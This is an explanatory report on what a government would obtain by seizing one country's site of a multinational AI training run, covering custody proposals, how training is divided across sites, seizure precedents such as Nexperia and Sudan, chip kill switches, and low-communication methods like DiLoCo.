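# What a Host State Obtains by Seizing One Site of a Multi-Country AI Training Run

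## How a training run is spread over several countries

Training a large AI model is a single calculation that runs for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a file of numbers, called the weights, which anyone who holds it can copy and run. A government can in principle seize the chips on its territory, and the file with them. Some researchers who favour an international AI project would therefore spread the chips, and the model itself, over several countries, so that no government could take the model on its own. What a host state would gain by seizing its own site (one data centre, or a group of neighbouring ones) depends largely on how the run divides the model between the sites.

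### The custody proposals

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most specific plan. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding members, which in the draft treaty are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights, give each founding member a part, and allow decryption only if two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) agreed. Leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

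Both safeguards are meant mainly to constrain the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half the machines. The author worries that Washington might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The author proposes the encryption scheme only "if technically feasible" and calls the whole note work in progress.

The plan does not specify how the data centres would divide the calculation among themselves, which is the more important half of the design if a site is seized. Encryption protects a stored copy of the weights, but chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form while training. Some methods calculate directly on encrypted or secretly shared numbers. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the extra computation at more than 1,000-fold for one family of these methods and more than 24-fold for another, and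 rules out both for large models. It proposes a method that needs much less computation, in which each party holds a different part of the weights, unencrypted, and every use of the model requires every party's machines. This gives weaker protection, because a party can try to rebuild the parts it lacks and use the model alone.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) focus more on pooling resources than on custody. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they argue that "bridge powers", countries with talent and computing capacity but too little of either to reach the frontier alone, should build models together. They envisage a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and expect that members could link data centres across borders for some of the training. They also note that multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent.

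No project like the Forethought plan exists. The nearest real venture is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the participating governments plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year for five years to an open, non-profit laboratory. Work should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Because the laboratory will use shared computing for open science, it has much less reason than a project like the Forethought plan to keep a model out of its members' hands.

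### What the machines do in a training step

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. The list passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies it by large tables of weights, mixes in information from the other tokens, and outputs a new list of the same length. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model consists of its architecture (the design of the layers) and its weights, and anyone who has both can run it without help.

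Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the machines run a batch of text forward through the layers, which pass along intermediate lists of numbers called activations. The machines then compare the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. The size of the error is called the loss. Working backward from the last layer to the first, the machines calculate gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

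Most large runs use an optimizer that stores information from earlier steps. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients, another of their squares, and a high-precision copy of the weight. This optimizer state is several times larger than the model. The optimizer state is needed to resume the run exactly where it stopped, but not to run the finished model.

Martic and colleagues describe the same step with the model split across a border. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the text through her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob completes the forward pass, computes the loss, runs the backward pass through his layers and sends Alice the gradients she needs to finish it. Each updates only their own weights and never sees the other's, though Alice sees all the activations and gradients that pass between them.

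### The example run

In this invented example, a model with 400 billion weights in 120 layers and a width of 16,384 trains on 15 trillion tokens. It is close in size to Llama 3 405B, an openly released model from Meta, which has 406 billion weights and the same width. Four sites in four countries share the work equally. Each site has 10,000 accelerators (specialised chips), and each accelerator averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, including time spent waiting.

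The amount of calculation follows from the training step. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the machines must work out both how the loss depends on each weight and what signal to pass to the layer below. That makes six operations per weight per token:

6 × (4 × 10^11 weights) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

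Four sites together deliver 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in about 26 days. One site alone would need about 104 days. A host with half of the machines, as the United States would have under Forethought's plan, would need 52.

Storage needs are modest by comparison. The weights take up 0.8 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes each, which fits on a single large disk. The training state takes up 4.8 TB at 12 bytes per weight (4 for the high-precision weight and 4 for each of the two running averages).

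A mid-sized country could easily host any of these sites. Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER has 24,000 GPUs, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The whole example run would use about 25 million accelerator-hours, a quarter of what the European initiative's governments plan to provide each year. The example run is also smaller than current frontier runs. Forethought's draft treaty would require the project's approval only for training above 10^27 operations, about 28 times as many as the example run uses, and a run of that size would occupy one of the example sites for about eight years. A real project would also have larger sites, so fractions such as "a quarter of the weights" or "half of the original training cost" apply to it much better than the figures in days and terabytes do.

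### Four ways to divide the work

No single chip can hold a model of this size together with its training state, so engineers divide every large run over many machines, usually in several ways at once. Meta combined four kinds of division to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora*, while the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 chose a different mix. What a host state obtains depends mainly on how the run is divided between countries, because seizing a site would give it all the pieces held there, however they were divided among the machines.

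**Data parallelism** gives every site a complete copy of the model and different text to train on. After each step the sites exchange gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The gradients contain one number for every weight in the model, which comes to 0.8 TB in the example run at 2 bytes per number. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) measured 1.4 to 5 gigabits a second between distant regions of a public cloud. At 5 gigabits a second, sending the gradients once would take 21 minutes. Sites with full copies therefore need much faster links or a low-communication method that exchanges updates far less often.

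Some memory-saving variants of data parallelism split the optimizer state among the copies, and some split the weights as well. Even when the weights are split, each site has to run its own text through every layer, so the full set of weights passes through its machines at every step.

Governments may also like data parallelism because it could let them keep control of their own data. Abecassis and colleagues point to a French–British collaboration on federated learning, a relative of data parallelism in which each computing centre contributes to shared training while keeping control of its own datasets. A project that let members keep their data at home would probably place a full copy of the model in every member country.

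**Pipeline parallelism** arranges the sites in a row, with each site holding a consecutive block of layers, called a stage. In the example run, the first site would hold layers 1 to 30, the second layers 31 to 60, and so on. The only data crossing a border are activations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass. Each token requires 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, in each direction. The run processes 6.7 million tokens a second, so each border link would carry about 1.7 terabits a second each way. That is roughly nine times the capacity of the fastest single ports that Chen and colleagues list for campuses up to 40 km apart, but the traffic flows steadily between two fixed points, and governments could lease or lay the fibre for it.

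Compression could reduce the traffic between stages. Avraham and colleagues, who work at the decentralised-training company Pluralis Research, cut it by a factor of about 100. With their system, 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer hardware on ordinary internet connections, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. The model had seven stages, and each participant held only one, although services that Pluralis hosted saved the checkpoints (copies of the training state from which a run can resume). This is good evidence that stages can be far apart on poor connections, but weaker evidence that the method works at the scale of the example run, which involves about 1,400 times as much calculation.

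Chen and colleagues compared the two options for distant data centres and found pipeline parallelism generally better. The gradients that full copies exchange grow with the number of weights, whereas the traffic between stages grows only with the width of the model and the amount of text. Delay remains a problem because a stage sits idle while it waits for input from far away. Reordering the work so that each stage always has another small batch to process cut training time by up to 33.6% in their tests, with no extra memory. A pipeline is therefore preferable for both engineering and custody reasons, at least where the sites synchronise at every step.

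**Tensor parallelism** cuts every layer into slices. Each machine computes its part of a layer's output, and the machines must combine their partial results before any of them can continue. If the slices sat in different countries, the example run would need at least 240 exchanges per batch, one in each of its 120 layers on the way forward and another on the way back. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km, so over that distance the exchanges would add at least 1.2 seconds per batch, during which the machines would be mostly idle. A pipeline over the same distance has six crossings, which add 30 milliseconds. More bandwidth would not reduce these delays, because they are set by the speed of light in glass. Engineers therefore keep tensor slices on chips with very fast direct connections, typically inside one server. A project could still accept this delay for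 the sake of custody, but the run would be very slow.

**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks (the experts) and a small router sends each token to a few of them. It places the experts on different machines, so tokens must travel out and back at every such layer, in amounts that vary with the text. Chen and colleagues also consider this a poor fit for links between data centres. Mixture-of-experts models strengthen the case for a pipeline between countries, because the additional experts add weights, and therefore gradients to exchange, without widening the activations.

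| Division across the border | What crosses it | What one of four equal sites holds | Over long distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients or updates for the whole model | All 400 billion weights (0.8 TB); 4.8 TB of training state, or 1.2 TB if the sites divide it | Workable with very fast links or infrequent exchange |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and gradients at the edge of each stage | 30 complete layers, 100 billion weights (0.2 TB); 1.2 TB of training state | Workable, and generally the better choice |
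| Tensor parallelism | Partial results in every layer | A quarter of each of the 120 layers, with the same sizes as above | Very slow |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens on their way to and from experts | The shared parts and a quarter of the experts (the example run has none) | Difficult |

A run can also combine copying the model with dividing it. Two of the four sites could hold one copy, half the layers each, while the other two held a second copy. Each host would then have half of the model, and the run could survive the loss of a site. In a single chain of four stages, a government that shut its site would stop the whole run and take away layers that no other site was training. The partners would want backup copies for this case, and where they kept them would matter as much as how they divided the model.

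### A common measure

A state that seizes a quarter of a model's weights, such as 30 of its 120 layers, cannot use them alone to answer questions. The layers may save the state much of the work of training a model that can, or almost none. Comparing the different things a state might seize therefore requires a measure of the work each would save.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, supply one. They also work at Pluralis Research, and they want contributors to a shared run to be able to charge for the model afterwards, which fails if a participant can walk away with an equivalent. Their excludability ratio is

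E = C(M′) / C(M)

where C(M) is the compute that it takes to train the model M in the shared run, and C(M′) is the compute that a participant spends to obtain another model, M′, of equivalent performance.

Long and colleagues include in C(M′) the compute a participant contributed to the run. The ratio here counts only the extra training needed after the seizure, because a host state would have contributed its site in any case and at that point cares about the work still ahead. For example, a state that hosts one of four equal sites and finds a complete copy of the finished model there scores 0.25 on the original definition, because it supplied a quarter of the compute, and 0 on this one. A ratio of 0 means that the state already has the finished model, and a ratio of 1 means that the seized material saves it no training.

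Counted this way, the ratio is nearly the same as the "hardness of model completion", a measure that Martic and colleagues introduced in 2018. They replace some of a trained model's weights with fresh random ones and record how much training restores the original performance, as a fraction of the training first needed to reach it. Their definition refers to the fastest retraining method available, but nobody can try every method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound. Martic and colleagues thought it likely that much faster methods exist. A low measured ratio therefore shows that a division protects little, but a high one does not guarantee security, because it shows only that the methods tried so far needed a lot of training.

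In the example run, each 0.1 in the ratio adds about ten days on one site, so a ratio of 0.5 would delay the state by 52 days. This assumes that the state can operate the seized machines and has the data and people to use them. Long and colleagues treat a shared run as unviable when a small group of individuals could afford C(M′). A ratio of 0.5 would be a strong defence against such a group, since half the cost of a frontier run is far beyond private means. Long and colleagues also assume that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. A host state controls a quarter of them in the example run, or half in Forethought's plan, and a ratio that would defeat any private participant might delay a government by only a few weeks.

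## The machines, and whether the state can run them

One example site could train the whole model in 104 days, but only if the state can keep 10,000 accelerators running without the company that managed them, and possibly without the firms that built them. Whether it can do so depends partly on how it takes control.

### How a seizure can happen

In a sudden seizure, police or soldiers enter the building, remove the operator's staff and cut the outside links. The partners have little time to erase anything, but the state ends up with machines that its own people have never managed.

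A prepared seizure follows months of covert access. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) describe how people could gain such access in colocation facilities, where several companies rent racks in one building. Local contractors constantly swap servers, and anyone with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or alter components. Shah and Feldman worry mainly about rival tenants and foreign spies, but a host government would find the work easier because it can recruit local staff and inspect deliveries at the border. By the day of the seizure, it might know the network's layout, have spare parts in a warehouse and hold a copy of the files.

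International law gives the partners little protection against this kind of preparation. Kurosaki (2026) points out in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that copying weights doesn't damage or interrupt anything, so it falls below the threshold at which most Western governments recognise a breach of sovereignty. Kurosaki is writing about intrusions from abroad. A host acting on its own soil presumably has even more freedom, and the partners would have to rely on the project's treaty.

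A government can also leave the operator in place and compel it by law. In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while regular production continued. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), for up to a year the company could not move operations or dismiss executives without approval, and the Act also allows orders to surrender goods temporarily for inspection. A similar order against a data centre would keep the staff at work, the supplier contracts in force and the power on. This is probably the best way to obtain a working site, although it may give the partners time to erase their files.

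The operator could also receive a contrary order from its own government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operate 18% of them by number, 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Domestic companies operate only 11% by value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, investment stands in for computing capacity, and projects with no identifiable operator make up 36% of the value. Still, they suggest that in many host states, the people who know how to run a seized site would work for a foreign company. A multinational project could choose its operators with this in mind.

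### What runs without outside help

Accelerators can run without their maker's permission. The best evidence comes from smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Buyers would probably have stopped paying if the chips needed official support to work. The example site holds about 2% as many chips.

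Broken accelerators are a slower problem. Under an embargo, the state would have to take parts from other machines or buy them on the black market. If 2% of the accelerators failed every month and nobody replaced them, retraining the model would take 108 days instead of 104. At 10% a month, it would take about 130. A run can tolerate gradual losses if the staff can rearrange the work around the failed machines.

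The network inside the site is more fragile, because one switch serves many accelerators and a synchronised run is only as fast as its slowest part. Switches keep working on their installed settings, but when one fails, someone has to understand those settings and find a compatible replacement. The state doesn't need the links to the other three countries if it retrains alone. Storage is the easiest part, because disks and storage servers are ordinary commercial goods with many suppliers.

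Electricity comes from the host's own grid. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana with the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors. At the same power per processor, the example site would draw about 16 megawatts, which a mid-sized country can easily supply. Transformers and backup generators may come from abroad, and replacements can be slow to arrive.

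Cooling may be the hardest thing for the state to improvise. A rack of accelerators draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centres would have to be rebuilt to run such racks. If the pumps or their control system failed, safety circuits would shut down the chips within minutes, and the state might have no other building ready for them. The chips would be easier to move than to house. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, but the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, is much harder to steal.

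The Brookings paper, which sets out the questions for a longer research project, also warns that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Its main example is Iran's attack on Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on 1 March 2026, when drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). It first expected recovery to take "at least a day", according to 404 Media. Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

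AWS had its own engineers and normal access to suppliers. It was also working in a war zone and could move customers elsewhere, so its recovery may have been slow partly because it chose to replace equipment instead of repairing it. Even so, a state under embargo would probably do worse. The 104-day estimate is for a site that changes hands without serious damage, and partners willing to destroy the building could make that estimate worthless.

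### What earlier takeovers left working

No known case involves a large AI training site. The closest comparisons are a chip plant in China and a group of telecoms data centres in Sudan.

After the Dutch order, Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary declared itself independent. The European headquarters stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, because the subsidiary refused to pay for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). The subsidiary's plant had handled about half of the company's volume. In March 2026 headquarters disabled the office accounts of every employee in China. This "significantly" disrupted work and affected the software that turns orders into production, but the subsidiary soon had most operations running again, according to The Standard's *Nexperia China unit says most operations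 have resumed*. Headquarters denied that it had touched any manufacturing system.

The same month, the subsidiary began making its own chips from wafers of a size that Nexperia does not produce in Europe. The chips were relatively simple components such as rectifiers, and the subsidiary did not disclose its wafer supplier, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). The Dutch government had by then suspended its order, a move that its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents as a constructive step in talks with Beijing, but Nexperia did not regain control of its Chinese operations. In November 2026 a Dutch court threatened Wingtech with fines of up to €300 million if it did not follow the court's latest instructions, and Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's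 *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Local management and the Chinese owner, not the Chinese state, took over that plant, so it is an imperfect precedent for a seizure. It does show that local staff can recover from a remote lockout of office systems, and that losing an imported input does more damage. A data centre is less vulnerable to that loss than a chip plant at first, since its expensive inputs are already installed and it mostly consumes electricity and water. Over several years it is more vulnerable, because very few countries can make even a modest substitute for a frontier accelerator, whereas the subsidiary could turn to another source of wafers for simple parts.

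In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force fighting the army, took control of the main Khartoum data centres of all three large mobile operators, according to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*. Global Voices reported that in February 2024 the RSF shut down two operators' switchboards and sabotaged equipment belonging to the third, although an RSF source denied responsibility for the outages. Industry sources in The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say* said the RSF could switch the networks off without permanent damage.

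Force could evidently stop a service, but restoring one took engineers, fuel and safe access to the equipment. According to sources in Citizen Digital's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*, RSF soldiers had threatened the blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur, a region the RSF itself largely controlled. An industry official blamed the Darfur outage on a lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions. The operator Sudani resumed service by setting up a new data centre in Port Sudan. A government in firm control of its territory would have far fewer of these problems than a militia in a civil war.

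### Switching the machines off from abroad

Operators already manage their machines remotely, so as long as the connection is up, they can stop a job, lock accounts, erase disks or destroy encryption keys from another country. These measures can deny the state the files, but they do little lasting harm to the hardware. Whoever has physical possession can usually reset a server and install new software, which takes days or weeks for a whole site.

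Signed firmware is also standard in 2026. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and modern accelerators load only versions that carry their maker's cryptographic signature. The installed version keeps working after a seizure, but the state cannot modify it and may receive no further repairs or security fixes. If makers added a disabling function to their firmware, the signature requirement would also stop a new owner from loading its own version without that function.

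Licence checks are a smaller obstacle. Some commercial programs for managing or sharing accelerators contact a licence server and lose functions when the licence lapses. Much of the software for training language models is open-source and contains no such check, so a competent team could replace the lost functions.

No AI chip on the market has a publicly known kill switch. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

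The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. One option is to measure how long signals take to travel between a chip and trusted servers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act in November 2026, and that the committee version from March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement. Location checks would be of little use against a host state, because the partners already know where the site is. The bill's text also rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the bill would have officials assess further mechanisms, including ones that slow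 or disable chips.

A separate US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). A foreign government that had seized a data centre would have little reason to fear the fine.

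Forethought's plan, which would make kill switches available to the leaders of every founding member, would therefore need something that nobody has deployed at this scale. A switch triggered by a signal fails if the host cuts the connection first. A chip that stops unless it regularly receives fresh permission avoids this problem, but a broken cable or a quarrel among the partners could then halt a legitimate run. A host with a good laboratory and plenty of time might get around either design, though repeating the work on 10,000 chips would be slow. Even if every accelerator stayed disabled, the state would keep the building, the power supply, the cooling, the ordinary servers and any readable data on the disks.

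### What survives a power cut

A running site holds far more data than its disks do. The 10,000 accelerators at one example site have 800 TB of memory in total if each has 80 GB, as an H100 does. The model's complete training state takes up 4.8 TB. During the run, the accelerators' memory contains the current weights and optimizer state, or the site's share of them, along with activations. The servers that feed the accelerators also have memory, which contains batches of text and sometimes a recent copy of the training state.

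Both kinds of memory normally lose their contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, while disks keep theirs. A power cut therefore erases the work done since the last checkpoint, perhaps an hour out of 26 days, but leaves any checkpoint stored at the site intact.

| | Site still running | Power cut, disks intact | Power cut, disks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Current weights and optimizer state, or the site's share; activations | Nothing | Nothing |
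| Host memory | Batches of text; perhaps a recent training state and disk keys | Nothing | Nothing |
| Disks | Any checkpoints, training text, code and logs stored there | The same, unless encryption makes them unreadable | Nothing, if the erasure finished |
| Accelerators, network, power and cooling equipment | Working | Working after a restart | Working after new software |

Seizing a site while it is still running is therefore most valuable when the disks are encrypted or hold no checkpoint, but it is hard to do. A synchronised run stalls when one site loses contact with the others, and the software usually ends the job after a short wait, which frees the memory. A state that cuts the links to prevent remote erasure may therefore lose the contents of memory, unless preparation or a cooperative operator lets it save them first. Some processors also encrypt their memory while they work,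 so keeping them powered on is not enough to make it readable.

Erasure also has limits. Destroying the key to an encrypted disk takes a moment, but overwriting a large unencrypted disk can take hours, and soldiers may arrive before the overwriting finishes. Whoever holds the disk could then recover any remaining data.

### What the site is worth

In the worst of these cases, where every file is gone, the state still has the machines, which can repeat the whole run in 104 days if they all keep working. If half the accelerators are lost to damage, missing parts or a shortage of cooling, the site delivers 2 × 10^18 operations a second and the run takes 208 days. It would take just as long if a team got only half the usual speed out of intact machines. In either case, each 0.1 in the excludability ratio delays the state by 21 days instead of ten, so a given division of the model protects the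 partners for twice as long. Sabotaging the machines and withholding part of the weights therefore reinforce each other.

A complete copy of the finished weights would save the state the 104 days it would need to repeat the run on the seized accelerators. If the accelerators have four years of useful life left, they could repeat the run 14 times, so they are worth much more than the weights in compute. They are also worth more in money, since the accelerators cost $300 million at an assumed $30,000 each, while the 25 million accelerator-hours in the whole run cost $50 million at an assumed $2 each.

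For a larger run, a complete copy of the weights would instead be worth more than everything the machines could still compute. One site would need eight years for a run at Forethought's threshold, twice the remaining life of its chips. The cost of the final run also understates the cost of developing a model, because it excludes failed experiments, data and the work of the staff.

Seizing the chips also affects the partners differently from copying the weights. Seizure deprives them of a quarter of their computing capacity, which they can rebuild if they can buy more chips. If the state copies the weights, the partners still have their own, but they can never get the state's copy back.

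## When every site holds a full copy of the model

The best-tested way of training across distant sites puts a full copy of the model in every host state. Standard data parallelism needs very fast links between the sites. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps between exchanges, so ordinary links are enough. A state that seizes one of these sites already has the weights on the seized machines, so it does not need to spend 104 days repeating the run.

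### One round of DiLoCo

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into rounds of four steps:

1. Every site copies the current shared weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the inner optimizer). H is typically 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with, and sends the difference.
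4. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, averages the differences, updates the shared weights and returns them to every site.

*SNOO* (2025) writes out the merge in full. For four sites it is

Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t), for each site i

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄) / 4

m(t) = μ m(t−1) + Δ

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η [Δ + μ m(t)]

Here θ(t−1) is the shared model at the start of round t, and θᵢ(t) is site i's copy after its local steps. The momentum m is a decaying sum of past differences, which keeps the shared weights moving in a consistent direction. The number η sets the size of the update, and μ sets how slowly the influence of past rounds decays. Douillard and colleagues use η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the new shared model would be the average of the four copies.

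If each step of the example run covers 16 million tokens across the four sites, a step takes 2.4 seconds and a round of 500 steps takes 20 minutes. At 4 bits per number, one site's differences come to 0.2 TB, which a 5-gigabit link can send in about five minutes.

| Moment in the round | On each site in the example run |
|---|---|
| Start | The shared weights (1.6 TB at 4 bytes each), identical on all four sites; the site's own inner optimizer state |
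| During the local steps | The site's own copy with its optimizer state (4.8 TB), and the shared weights it started from |
| While sending the difference | The same, plus the difference (0.2 to 0.8 TB) |
| After the merge | The new shared weights, and the same inner optimizer state as before |

Each site holds at least one complete model throughout the round, and usually two. The sites do not share their inner optimizer state. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising it, but this tripled the traffic without significantly improving the model. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the whole family of methods.

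### Tests over long distances

The original experiments were small. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights on eight groups of machines, which communicated once every 500 steps. They measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. It worked about as well when each group trained on a different kind of text, which would matter to governments that want to keep their data at home.

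*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Google has since built for much larger systems. The sites, called learners, no longer wait for one another. At each step, a central program called the syncer collects one of the model's 24 fragments from whichever learners are ready, merges their versions and sends the result back. Every learner still holds all 24 fragments. A learner that joins late, or returns after a long failure, receives a full copy of the weights and inner optimizer state from another learner. A project using this system would therefore give the entire model to any country that joined halfway through.

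Google used the system to train a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, but the technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. In a simulation of eight data centres training a model of 5 billion weights, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones accounts for a factor of four in that difference.

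Training also continues when a whole learner disappears. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the available machine time on useful work. Conventional training reached 58% if it could continue without the failed machines, and 27% if it could not. After a seizure with full copies, unlike in a single pipeline, the other three sites of the example run could continue at three quarters of the original speed and the state at one quarter, so neither side could stop the other by withdrawing.

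*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller run, which trained a model of 0.6 billion weights on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 of a centralised run with the same number of steps. A run on only two of the machines reached 37.5 and processed text at less than a third of the centralised speed. The team concludes that cross-site training is useful for pooling scattered computing time but does not yet compete with a single cluster.

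How the run ended matters more to a host state than its score. The Finnish and American machines trained together and then dropped out, and the Dutch one carried on alone with the shared model. The software allows any number of active sites, and gives the current weights to any site that joins. If a government cut its site off from the others, that site would be in the same technical position as the Dutch machine.

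The evidence on quality is mixed. Google found no consistent loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion weights with eight learners. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found that their version did worse than conventional training from the start, a result the Decoupled DiLoCo team acknowledges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the penalty for larger runs, using a method Rahman describes as typically pessimistic. By that estimate, seven small sites training 160 billion weights achieve about 60% of the efficiency of one cluster. A project that chose DiLoCo might therefore waste some computation, but its members would still end up with the complete model. The waste would also make repeating the run more expensive for a state than keeping its copy.

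All these runs are far below the frontier. Rahman calibrates the model partly on Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model that participants trained over the internet. Their machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, so communication was hardly a constraint, but Covenant-72B has less than a fifth as many weights as the model in the example run. Rahman also cites a 2025 feasibility study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged that a developer could link 23 large data centres, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, with 4,800 km of fibre. Google calls its own system practical for production-level training. This evidence doesn't show whether a frontier developer already trains a single model across several countries, but it does make a run like the example technically plausible, at least on the networking side.

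### How good one site's copy is between merges

The four copies diverge during a round because each trains on different text. A state that seized its site just before a merge would have a version that no other site had, without the updates made to the other three since the last merge.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in a model of 1.5 billion weights with eight copies. It compared each copy with the average of all eight by the distance between their weights and by how much their predictions differed on the same text. The second measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when the predictions are identical and 0.83 or 1, depending on the convention, when they have nothing in common.

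| Local steps between merges | Largest distance in weights | Largest distance in predictions | Perplexity of the merged model after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conventional training) | 0 | 0 | 17.53 |
| 100 | 65.5 | 0.21 | 18.65 |
| 500 | 148.1 | 0.26 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 204.2 | 0.27 | 28.17 |

The weights moved three times as far apart when the interval grew from 100 steps to 1,000, but the predictions differed only slightly more. Both distances returned to zero at every merge. Neither distance measures how much worse a single copy is than the average, since two models can make different predictions and be equally good. The last column shows that rare merging also seriously damaged the shared model in this experiment, which counts against merging rarely as a way to make each site's copy less useful.

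Indirect evidence suggests that a copy can train well on its own. Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of the differences that the sites sent. A site whose difference was lost kept training from its own weights for another 500 steps, and the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse, even with different kinds of text at each site. In Avraham and colleagues' training run over the internet, the copies of each stage averaged one twentieth of their weights at a time, so 400 steps passed before the same weights were averaged again. Some of these exchanges failed, with no measurable effect on the training loss.

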